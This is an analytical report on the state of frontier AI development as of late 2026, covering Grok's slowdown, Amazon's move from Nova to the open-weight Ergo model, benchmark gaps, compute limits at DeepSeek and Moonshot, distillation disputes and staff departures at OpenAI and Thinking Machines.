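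The harder version 5 of the Intelligence Index was a setback for SpaceXAI, as it was for Meta. Artificial Analysis named no Grok model among the top six, the lowest of which scored 50, or as the leader on any of the nine tests. If it ran the full index on Grok 4.7, the model scored no more than 50. Grok 4.6, which was two points behind the best public model in August, now scores 31 on the slightly revised version 5.0.1. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36 on version 5.

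| Model | Status | Total parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | released July 2025 | about 3 trillion | 73, first place (version then in use) |
| Grok 4.3 | released April 2026 | 0.5 trillion | 53 (version 4.0), about 38 (4.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | released July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 54 (4.1) |
| Grok 4.6 | released August 2026 | not disclosed | 61 (4.1.1), 31 (5.0.1) |
| Grok 4.7 | released September 2026 | more than Grok 4.6 | at most 50 if tested (5) |
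| Grok 4.8 | in testing, December 2026 | 2.5 trillion | none |

SpaceXAI then slowed down. In June Musk had promised a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. The company released one in each of the next three months, but no new flagship in October or November. In September Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish training within the week, but it was only entering reinforcement learning on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He partly blamed the software rewrite, which had replaced JAX, Google's framework for training models, and SGLang, an open-source program for running them. He said Grok 4.8's scores were rising but its current state did not impress him.

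Grok 5 is even later, as Musk planned in late 2025 to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by December 7. He has mentioned models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters without saying which will be called Grok 5. SpaceX intends to train it on data from the company's 25 years of engineering. That data could give SpaceXAI an advantage in rocket and satellite work that no competitor can copy, though much of it may help little with the office and coding tasks that make up most of the index.

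On the day Grok 4.8 entered reinforcement learning, a user asked Musk whether it could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said no, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and thought Grok 5 might pass it in two or three months. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before. By the end of November, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. If Musk was right that Grok 4.7 only equals Claude Opus 5, then by December SpaceXAI had gone more than three months without matching Claude Fable 5.1, which was available by September 1.

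## Amazon's Nova models and their replacement by Ergo, 2023 to December 2026

Amazon owns the world's largest cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon had no known contract limiting the models it could build, unlike Microsoft, which was limited by its deal with OpenAI. Yet Amazon's Nova models trailed the leading models from their first release in December 2024, and in July 2026 the company stopped developing most of them. A new Amazon team released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Ergo scored within a point of the best public model on one coding test, but less than a third as high on another.

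### The AGI group and two startup deals

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set up an AGI group in 2023 under Rohit Prasad, who had long led work on the voice assistant Alexa. In November 2023, Reuters reported that Amazon was training a 2-trillion-parameter model code-named Olympus. Amazon never released a model under that name.

In 2024 Amazon brought in people with other experience through two deals similar to Microsoft's with Inflection. In June it hired David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, and the core team of his startup, Adept, which was building agents that operate ordinary software. Luan later ran a new research unit, the AGI Lab.

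In August Amazon hired Pieter Abbeel and two other founders of Covariant, a robotics startup, along with about a quarter of its staff. Amazon licensed Covariant's technology but did not buy the company, although *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) calls the deal an acquisition. Amazon wanted the team for its warehouse robots. Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley and an early OpenAI researcher, was also one of the best-known specialists in reinforcement learning, which was about to become much more important for language models.

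### Nova in 2024 and 2025

Amazon released the first Nova family in December 2024, with three language models (Micro, Lite and Pro), an image generator called Canvas and a video generator called Reel. It promoted them mainly on price. In Amazon's own tests, Nova Pro scored 46.9% on the GPQA science questions. In xAI's comparison two months later, GPT-4o scored 53.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0%, though both had come out before Nova Pro.

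Nova Premier, a larger model, followed in April 2025. Unlike some models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI, it did not reason step by step. TechCrunch noted that it trailed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in coding, science and mathematics. Amazon recommended it partly as a teacher model from which customers could distill smaller ones.

Nova 2 was a much bigger improvement. Amazon (2025) announced four models that December, claimed "industry-leading price-performance" for them, and introduced Nova Forge, which lets companies add their own data early in a model's training. Artificial Analysis scored a preview of Nova 2 Pro about 30 points above Nova Premier on the version of its index then in use. The preview was still roughly ten points below the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, and a little below OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April, so Amazon was more than seven months behind at that level.

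Prasad thought such comparisons were misleading. "None of these benchmarks are real," he told the journalist Alex Heath shortly before the launch. He thought a fair comparison would require every developer to use the same training data, and tests that none of them had seen. Heath noted that the argument suited Amazon, whose previous flagship was then 79th on Arena.

Prasad had a point, since Meta had shown that spring how far a developer could raise its rank by tuning a model to please voters. But Nova also trailed on tests with right and wrong answers, and Prasad offered no other measure on which it led. A year later, Amazon's own held-out tests showed a wider gap to the leaders than some public tests did.

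### Competing uses for Amazon's chips

AWS could sell nearly all its AI capacity, so giving chips to the Nova team left fewer to rent to customers. Jassy told investors in early 2025 that the business would be growing faster without its shortages.

Anthropic was the most important of these customers. Amazon had committed $8 billion to it by the end of 2024, and in October 2025 opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic's use. Each chip is rated at about two-thirds the speed of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 340,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the capacity Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using that December. Amazon profited from Anthropic's success both as its supplier of computing capacity and as a shareholder. It could also use Claude in its own products, including the new version of Alexa, so those products could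 have a good model even if Nova was weak.

OpenAI became another large customer in 2026. Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. At the 1.7 kilowatts per H100 used earlier for Colossus, 2 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, although Trainium chips have different power needs.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips so that it can depend less on Nvidia. It trained the first Nova models on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia chips, which made them more complicated to build because engineers have to tune training software separately for each type of chip. The investment in Trainium later helped Ergo, which runs very fast on the newest Trainium chips.

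Training a single large model would have taken little of Amazon's capacity. At six operations per active parameter per token, training a model with 55 billion active parameters, the size of Ergo, on 30 trillion tokens, as many as Microsoft used in the main pretraining stage of MAI-Base-1, takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At the rental prices Mirae assumed for Colossus 1, Amazon would have given up around $20 million in revenue. If the run used a tenth of all research compute, close to the share at OpenAI, all the research compute together would have cost about $200 million in lost rent. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. The estimate leaves out salaries and may understate the compute needed for reinforcement learning, but Amazon could have afforded several times as much.

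But Amazon divided its research capacity among many models. By the end of 2025 the Nova family included language models of several sizes, Canvas, Reel, a speech model called Sonic, a browser agent called Act, and Omni, which handled text, images, video and speech. Each line needed its own data, trial runs and testing. If six lines shared a research budget equally, dropping five would give the sixth six times as much compute without any new chips.

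### The July 2026 decision

The reorganization began seven months before the cuts became public. In December 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Jassy announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. He put the AGI group under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive who had run much of its infrastructure, and gave Abbeel a team for frontier models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) lists DeSantis's current responsibilities as AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. One executive could now settle disputes between Amazon's chip designers and the people training models on those chips.

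The Frontier Model Research (FMR) team was 11 months old when it released Ergo, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). That age is consistent with the date of Jassy's announcement.

Luan left in February 2026, and Amazon closed his AGI Lab in July after less than two years. The wider retreat became public on July 28, when Business Insider, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon was winding down Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas (summarized in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). Employees called the models' new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", because Amazon would still support existing customers but no longer make developing the models a priority. Amazon had presented Omni as a flagship less than eight months earlier.

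The fullest account of the reasoning is 李's article *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It says DeSantis planned to put engineers and computing power into a few competitive models instead of maintaining a large range. Sonic, Nova 2 Lite, Forge and Act kept their support, although several employees were unsure what would happen to these products. An Amazon spokesperson replied that AI models remained among the company's most important work and that it adjusted its range to suit customers.

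By July, FMR had been working for more than half a year, and the release was only four months away. The team had probably already chosen the design of its base model. The cuts may have freed chips and engineers for the later stages of training, but they cannot have prompted the project.

### Ergo's size, speed and price

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. TrustList's *Ergo launch* describes 256 experts, with 8 chosen for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek had published a design with the same expert counts for DeepSeek-V3 two years earlier. Microsoft had rejected a layout with a shared expert as too slow on its system, so Amazon still had to make the design work on its own hardware.

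The model can take in about a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000. It handles only text, unlike the abandoned Omni.

Anyone can download Ergo, modify it and use it commercially without a fee, subject to a use policy (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Few people can run it at home, because even the smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of eight H100s, before it processes any text. LeMagIT also expects most companies to find it hard to run on their own premises (*Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Many will therefore rent it from AWS, so Amazon gives up less by releasing the parameters than a company that depends on selling access to its models would.

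On AWS, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, which DeSantis insisted was not a promotional price. It generates more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 chips. A "Turbo" mode reaches 2,200 by adding a second processor, the Trainium3SR, designed for generating text. On a set of Amazon's own software tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the time difference presumably comes from the hardware rather than the model's capability.

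### Public and held-out tests

Alongside the launch, Amazon (2026) published an unusually informative comparison that covers nine public benchmarks and three sets of tasks from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training and calls them the most objective measure of how the model will do on customers' problems. Prasad had asked for tests that no developer has trained on and for models trained on identical data. Amazon's tasks come close to meeting the first condition, but the second still can't be met.

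The table shows nine of the 12 tests. Amazon ran most of them itself, including those of rival models.

| Test | Kind | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
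| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | public | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench (coding) | public | 23.5 | 24.1 | 63.5 | 10.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's software tasks) | held-out | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| Code Quality | held-out | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 22.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | held-out | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

On DeepSWE, Ergo is one point behind Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. If the test had 300 tasks, chance alone would typically move either score by about 2.5 points, so a one-point difference means little. On Ultra Long Horizon, however, Ergo is 52 points behind, so whether Amazon appears to have caught up depends on which benchmark is reported.

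The difficulty and length of the tasks seem to explain more of the difference than developers preparing their models for public tests. Such preparation may be part of it, but the scores do not divide neatly between public and held-out tests. Ergo is 49 points behind Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench Science and 38 behind on FrontierSWE, which are both public, and only 13 behind on AI SWE, which is held out.

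DeepSWE no longer separates strong models well. Eight of the 13 models in Amazon's full table score between 67 and 78. Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but trails them by 20 and 15 points, respectively, on AI SWE. GDPval-AA 1.0, a test of office work, separates strong models even less. Ergo scores 86.2, Meta's Muse Spark Open 86.3 and Fable 5.2 only 84.4.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. In a simple model where one wrong step ruins the result,

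chance of finishing = (chance of getting a step right)^(number of steps)

If the Ultra Long Horizon tasks took 100 steps, Ergo's score would mean that it gets 98.4% of steps right, and Fable 5.2's that it gets 99.7% right. At those rates, Ergo would finish 85% of ten-step tasks and Fable 5.2 would finish 97%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real models can notice and repair mistakes, but they show how the same difference in ability can produce a gap of 12 points on short tasks and 52 on long ones. To match Fable 5.2, Ergo would have to make about a fifth as many uncorrected errors as it does now.

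Held-out tests can favor their owner too. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests but loses to it on all three of Amazon's. Kimi's developer may have tuned it more closely to well-known benchmarks. But Amazon's engineers also know what work its businesses do, and if they trained Ergo on similar tasks, it would have an advantage even without having seen the test questions. Amazon also ran the rival models itself, which is another source of error, though probably a small one. It measured Kimi at 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Artificial Analysis had measured 67%.

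None of these objections helps explain Fable 5.2's lead. Amazon published the long-horizon result and had the most reason to want a different one, so any bias would have favored Ergo. The result is strong evidence that Amazon had not caught up.

### The size of the lag

Gillin reports that DeSantis told the launch audience Ergo was slightly behind the newest closed models. The best estimate of the gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

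Ergo scored 323 at its release, 175 days after Anthropic reached that level with Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became available in November. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gaps between laboratories longer.

Amazon lags by six months but may need more than six months to match Fable 5.2. The leaders gained roughly 14 points in the 12 weeks before September 1, when Claude Fable 5.1 stood at about 337. They gained another 31 in the next ten weeks, and Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. Amazon has to improve at that faster pace to keep its lag from growing.

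Ergo placed lower in an early ranking of models on agent tasks than one might expect from Amazon's own tests. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that it came fourth among open models and 32nd overall on the Agent Arena Index. It was the best American open-weight model, but only four points ahead of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, which did better in general chat.

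### Ergo's training data

Little is known about Ergo's training data. Amazon says it left out the held-out tasks, but this doesn't establish what it included. On the download site Hugging Face, Amazon labels the model as English and tags it for coding, which fits its test results but doesn't show where the text came from.

The source of the training data matters for judging how Amazon caught up as far as it did. A team that taught its model to reason without outside help, as Microsoft says it did, has shown more skill than one that trained on another model's answers. AWS sells access to Claude and many open-weight models, so Amazon could easily have obtained such answers, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's to build a competing model. There is no public evidence that Amazon used Claude's answers this way.

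### What changed between Nova and Ergo

Amazon was as rich in the Nova years as when it built Ergo, so money alone cannot explain the improvement. The new name also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Nova 2 Pro was a little over seven months behind the leaders at its launch, and Ergo a little under six. The two figures come from different indexes, but Amazon's progress over that year was clearly not dramatic. It had already closed much of the gap under Prasad, with Nova 2.

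FMR's narrower aims probably explain much of what followed. It built one text model for software and office tasks, while the Nova group had also worked on speech, images and video. This focus gave Ergo more attention and probably more chips. It also makes the comparison with Nova less fair, because Amazon gave up abilities that the coding tests do not measure.

Amazon already employed, in other roles, the two people it would put in charge, so the change in leadership did not require an expensive search like Meta's. DeSantis had been at the company since the 1990s, and Abbeel had been there for more than a year when Nova 2 came out. Luan, whom Amazon had hired specifically for his experience with AI agents, left before Ergo was finished. Amazon has not said how many of FMR's engineers came from the Nova group and how many were new, so outsiders cannot tell how much new expertise the team brought.

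Published methods clearly helped, as the match with DeepSeek-V3's expert layout suggests, but they don't explain the difference between Nova 2 and Ergo well. DeepSeek had published that design and its method for training reasoning models almost a year before Nova 2. Other companies could also read the same papers, yet in Amazon's tests Ergo scored 65.4 on AI SWE, compared with 39.4 for Mistral Large 4 and 26.4 for Reflection's Beam.

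Computing power is the hardest factor to rule out. Amazon's spending on data centers kept rising, Trainium3 came into use as FMR was getting started, and the company has not published the training compute of Nova 2 or Ergo, so Ergo may have been trained with much more. Amazon also reorganized the group under new leaders in response to a year of disappointing ranks, and the old group might have improved again with another year and the same chips.

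Amazon's partners still compete with its own model for hardware. At the launch, DeSantis promised more Trainium3SR capacity in the new year, Millward reports, and said Amazon would adapt its partners' models, as well as its own, to the new chips.

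## Developers that had skilled staff but less compute

xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had far more chips than one large training run needs, so their histories cannot show how far a skilled team gets without them. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, come closer to showing it, because American export controls limited their access to advanced chips. Start-ups founded by senior researchers from OpenAI and Google had experience but little compute at first. OpenAI and Google themselves lost many senior people while their computing power kept growing.

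### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek belongs to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. He said in a 2024 interview that the ban on shipments of advanced chips, rather than money, was the company's main problem.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China under the first export rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighboring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that sent data while the chips were calculating, limited how many machines each token could be sent to, and did most of the arithmetic in a less precise number format.

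These measures worked. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip did about 343 trillion useful operations a second, or 35% of its usual rated speed. Meta, which didn't face that restriction, got only 14% more from each chip when it trained Behemoth. SemiAnalysis later put V3 within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before V3, on a composite of four tests.

The V3 report's cost figure of $5.6 million caused a sensation. DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours of the full training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. At the three companies Epoch AI studied, final runs took roughly 10 to 23% of research compute. If the same was true at DeepSeek, it would have spent $25 million to $58 million on compute to get to V3. That excludes salaries and the added cost of owning chips rather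 than renting them for two months. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware, which suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips only by the standards of American developers.

DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Training it from V3's base model added little to the cost. It took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that September. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out six weeks earlier.

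DeepSeek did this without veterans of the American laboratories. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the backgrounds of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. These researchers were skilled, but they learned whatever they knew of OpenAI's and Google's methods mostly from publications, using the products, and their own experiments.

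DeepSeek then lost ground. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around the release of R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, it wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company said it would next scale up pretraining.

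### Publication and distillation

A developer that adopts a published method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has nearly the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. Moonshot tested those changes, but DeepSeek had already shown that the overall design worked with hundreds of billions of parameters. Moonshot also adopted Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimizer that the American researcher Keller Jordan had published online. In Moonshot's tests, Muon needed about half as much compute as the usual method to reach the same loss.

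Distillation can save even more compute in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a correct solution by trial and error before it can learn from it, and a weak model may need many attempts, whereas in distillation a teacher model supplies the whole solution at once.

When DeepSeek released R1, it compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and that copy scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. It fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with R1's help, and that copy scored 72.6% with no reinforcement learning of its own. Fine-tuning this way produces savings for developers that follow, but someone must first pay to train the stronger model.

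American developers say that Chinese ones have taken such examples from their models without permission. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and the rest to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data, but outsiders can't check this. It also favors strict export controls, which the accusation helps to justify.

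DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In the material published with the *Nature* paper, it said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although V3's web data included pages containing those models' answers. The denial is plausible for R1's reasoning because OpenAI hid o1's full chain of steps from users. The denial came five months before Anthropic's accusation and does not address Claude.

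The 3.4 million exchanges could have replaced a good deal of Moonshot's expensive post-training, but not its pretraining. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. However, they are four times as many examples as DeepSeek needed to turn Alibaba's small model into a strong reasoner. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have mattered much less.

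Developers also commonly distill models with permission. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, trained its first model partly on data from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot in Beijing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of Claude's habits may have passed through Kimi to a competitor of Anthropic.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

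By April 2026 the best Chinese models were level with those of xAI and Meta's laboratory, much richer latecomers with far more chips. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. xAI's Grok 4.3 and Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, scored in the same range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60.

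Moonshot passed both companies in July. Kimi K3, released on July 16, scored 57 on version 4.1, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to Artificial Analysis. No public model had scored above 56 on that version before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot reached this level about five weeks after Anthropic. Kimi K3 also came second on a private test of long office projects, so its strong performance was not limited to familiar questions.

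Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for K3, 104 billion of them active, compared with 1 trillion in total for the K2 series. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did with MAI-Base-1, the run took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 3. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s could finish that run in 55 days. A company may well be able to get 10,000 advanced chips, or rent them abroad, even if it cannot get half a million.

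A chip shortage probably hurts more in experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Consistent with this, K3 was not especially cheap to use. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated an average cost of $0.94 per task for K3, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model.

Estimates of how far the Chinese developers are behind depend on the tests used. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka estimated in November that K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was two months behind, and had raised that estimate to about three months by December 3.

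*How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six on public tests. K3.1 Pro's results on Amazon's longest held-out tasks, far below those of Claude Fable 5.2, are consistent with this. Developers would produce this pattern if they distilled or tuned for well-known benchmarks, or if they had too little compute for reinforcement learning on long tasks. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores.

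The leaders may also have data that papers and distillation do not provide. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could dominate one area of capability partly by training directly on feedback from their users. Cursor's records seem to have provided similar training data for Grok.

DeepSeek and Moonshot had the advantage that American rivals were not hiring away their skilled staff, so the Chinese cases do not show the effect of scarce compute alone. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) identifies this as one of the differences between Chinese start-ups and American ones, which compete with OpenAI and Meta for the same people.

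### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to release no commercial models before it.

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds for Safe Superintelligence (SSI): $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. SSI employs about 50 people. The Decoder reported in 2025 that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips for research.

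SSI's one prominent loss was Gross, its chief executive, who went to Meta in the summer of 2025. Sutskever took over his job and told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team" (SSI, *Updates*, 2025). That November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a smaller budget might be enough, because the large developers spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He argued that the difference in compute left for research is therefore smaller than the difference in their totals. OpenAI's figures partly support him, since serving customers took about half of its compute in 2025, but the other half was still far more than SSI could afford.

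In July 2026 SSI bought more compute through a deal with Nvidia. The deal gives it access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and raises its compute by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said the company had research that was "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia invested after seeing some of this research, which is mildly encouraging, although Nvidia also gains a customer.

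SSI had released no model, product or paper by late November 2026, and no index ranks it. A rumored August launch did not happen. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI is behind, because it never meant to compete on released models. It therefore provides no evidence either way about whether a small expert team can reach the frontier.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines is a better test because it has released models. Mira Murati founded it with several prominent colleagues in February 2025, a few months after leaving OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion that July. Kahn and Goldman put its valuation at $12 billion, while Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) puts it at $8 billion before the new money.

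Thinking Machines Lab soon lost much of its founding team. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta, and in January 2026 Murati dismissed another co-founder, Barret Zoph. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. The Decoder counted five departures in one week, four of them to OpenAI. Lilian Weng left in July. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* names five of Murati's founding colleagues, four of whom had left by then.

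Money seems to have been the main reason. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI was offering "insane packages", and also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans. Kahn and Goldman add that young laboratories may struggle to get enough chips. Thinking Machines' shortages were connected, since researchers want chips, investors pay for them, and investors dislike seeing founders leave. Nvidia later invested in the company and agreed to supply at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, but the target for installing them was early 2027, too late to help the models released in 2026.

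The first of these was Inkling, an open-weight model released on July 15. It scored 41, the best result for an American open-weight model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that a smaller version, Inkling Small, scored within a point of it two weeks later. All the scores below are from version 4.1 of the index.

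| Model | Release in 2026 | Active / total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | not disclosed | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 42 billion / 816 billion | 54 |
| Muse Spark | April 8 | not disclosed | 43 |
| Inkling | July 15 | 41 billion / 975 billion | 41 |
| Inkling Small | July 30 | 12 billion / 276 billion | 40 |

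Meta and Thinking Machines each assembled a new team in 2025, largely from OpenAI, and their first models scored almost the same, though Meta's came three months earlier. Meta then gained 11 points in four months. Its Muse Spark 1.2 scored 13 points higher than Thinking Machines' Inkling, which is about the same size, so model size cannot explain the gap. Meta had more compute for reinforcement learning and experiments, and it kept more of its new team through those months. It also wanted a general model, while Thinking Machines was selling a service for customizing models and was not trying to win on benchmarks.

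Thinking Machines has since improved, with Inkling 2 Small scoring 31 on version 5.0.2, compared with 13 for the first Inkling (Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*). That is still far below the frontier score of 58 when version 5 came out. On agent tasks, Inkling 2 Small ranked just behind Amazon's Ergo.

Anthropic shows that a start-up of this kind can succeed. A group of OpenAI researchers and managers founded it in 2021, and in March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in Arena's ranking. By then Amazon and Google had committed about $6 billion to the company. Anthropic had three years to catch up, and its founding group stayed together. It also started when only a handful of companies were training large models, so it had a smaller lead to close and its staff were offered less money to leave.

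### OpenAI after its departures

OpenAI lost more famous researchers than any of its rivals. Only three of its 11 founders remained by August 2024, when John Schulman, who had led much of its reinforcement learning work, moved to Anthropic. Murati, Zoph and the research chief, Bob McGrew, left that autumn, and Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT papers, left in December. Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that year that 67% of OpenAI's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

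OpenAI's rank on the Artificial Analysis index barely fell. The company released o1 in September 2024, took first place from xAI with GPT-5 in August 2025, and led again with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic overtook it in June, and OpenAI ranked second in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The departures may have done damage that did not show at once in OpenAI's ranking. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely used new model since GPT-4o, in May 2024, the month Sutskever left. OpenAI made its gains in that period mostly through reasoning, which needs less new pretraining. Google and Anthropic may have drawn closer partly as a result. But reasoning was the better investment at the time, so OpenAI might have made the same choice even if all its founders had stayed.

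Unlike a start-up, OpenAI had people to spare. It had well over a thousand employees in 2024, and Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, had already led the development of GPT-4. Its compute kept growing, and it won back Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading developers as a single ecosystem that hires "from the same small pool of researchers". A developer that hires from that pool can replace much of what it loses, and the new hires bring knowledge of what its rivals have tried.

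### Google and Gemini 4

Google seemed to be in decline in the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had shared first place on the index in early April, but in mid-July Google had no model above 50, a level that six other developers had reached. In August Axios reported setbacks with Gemini and an exodus of senior AI researchers, including Google's chief scientist. Axios also suggested that Meta or SpaceX might replace Google as investors' favorite.

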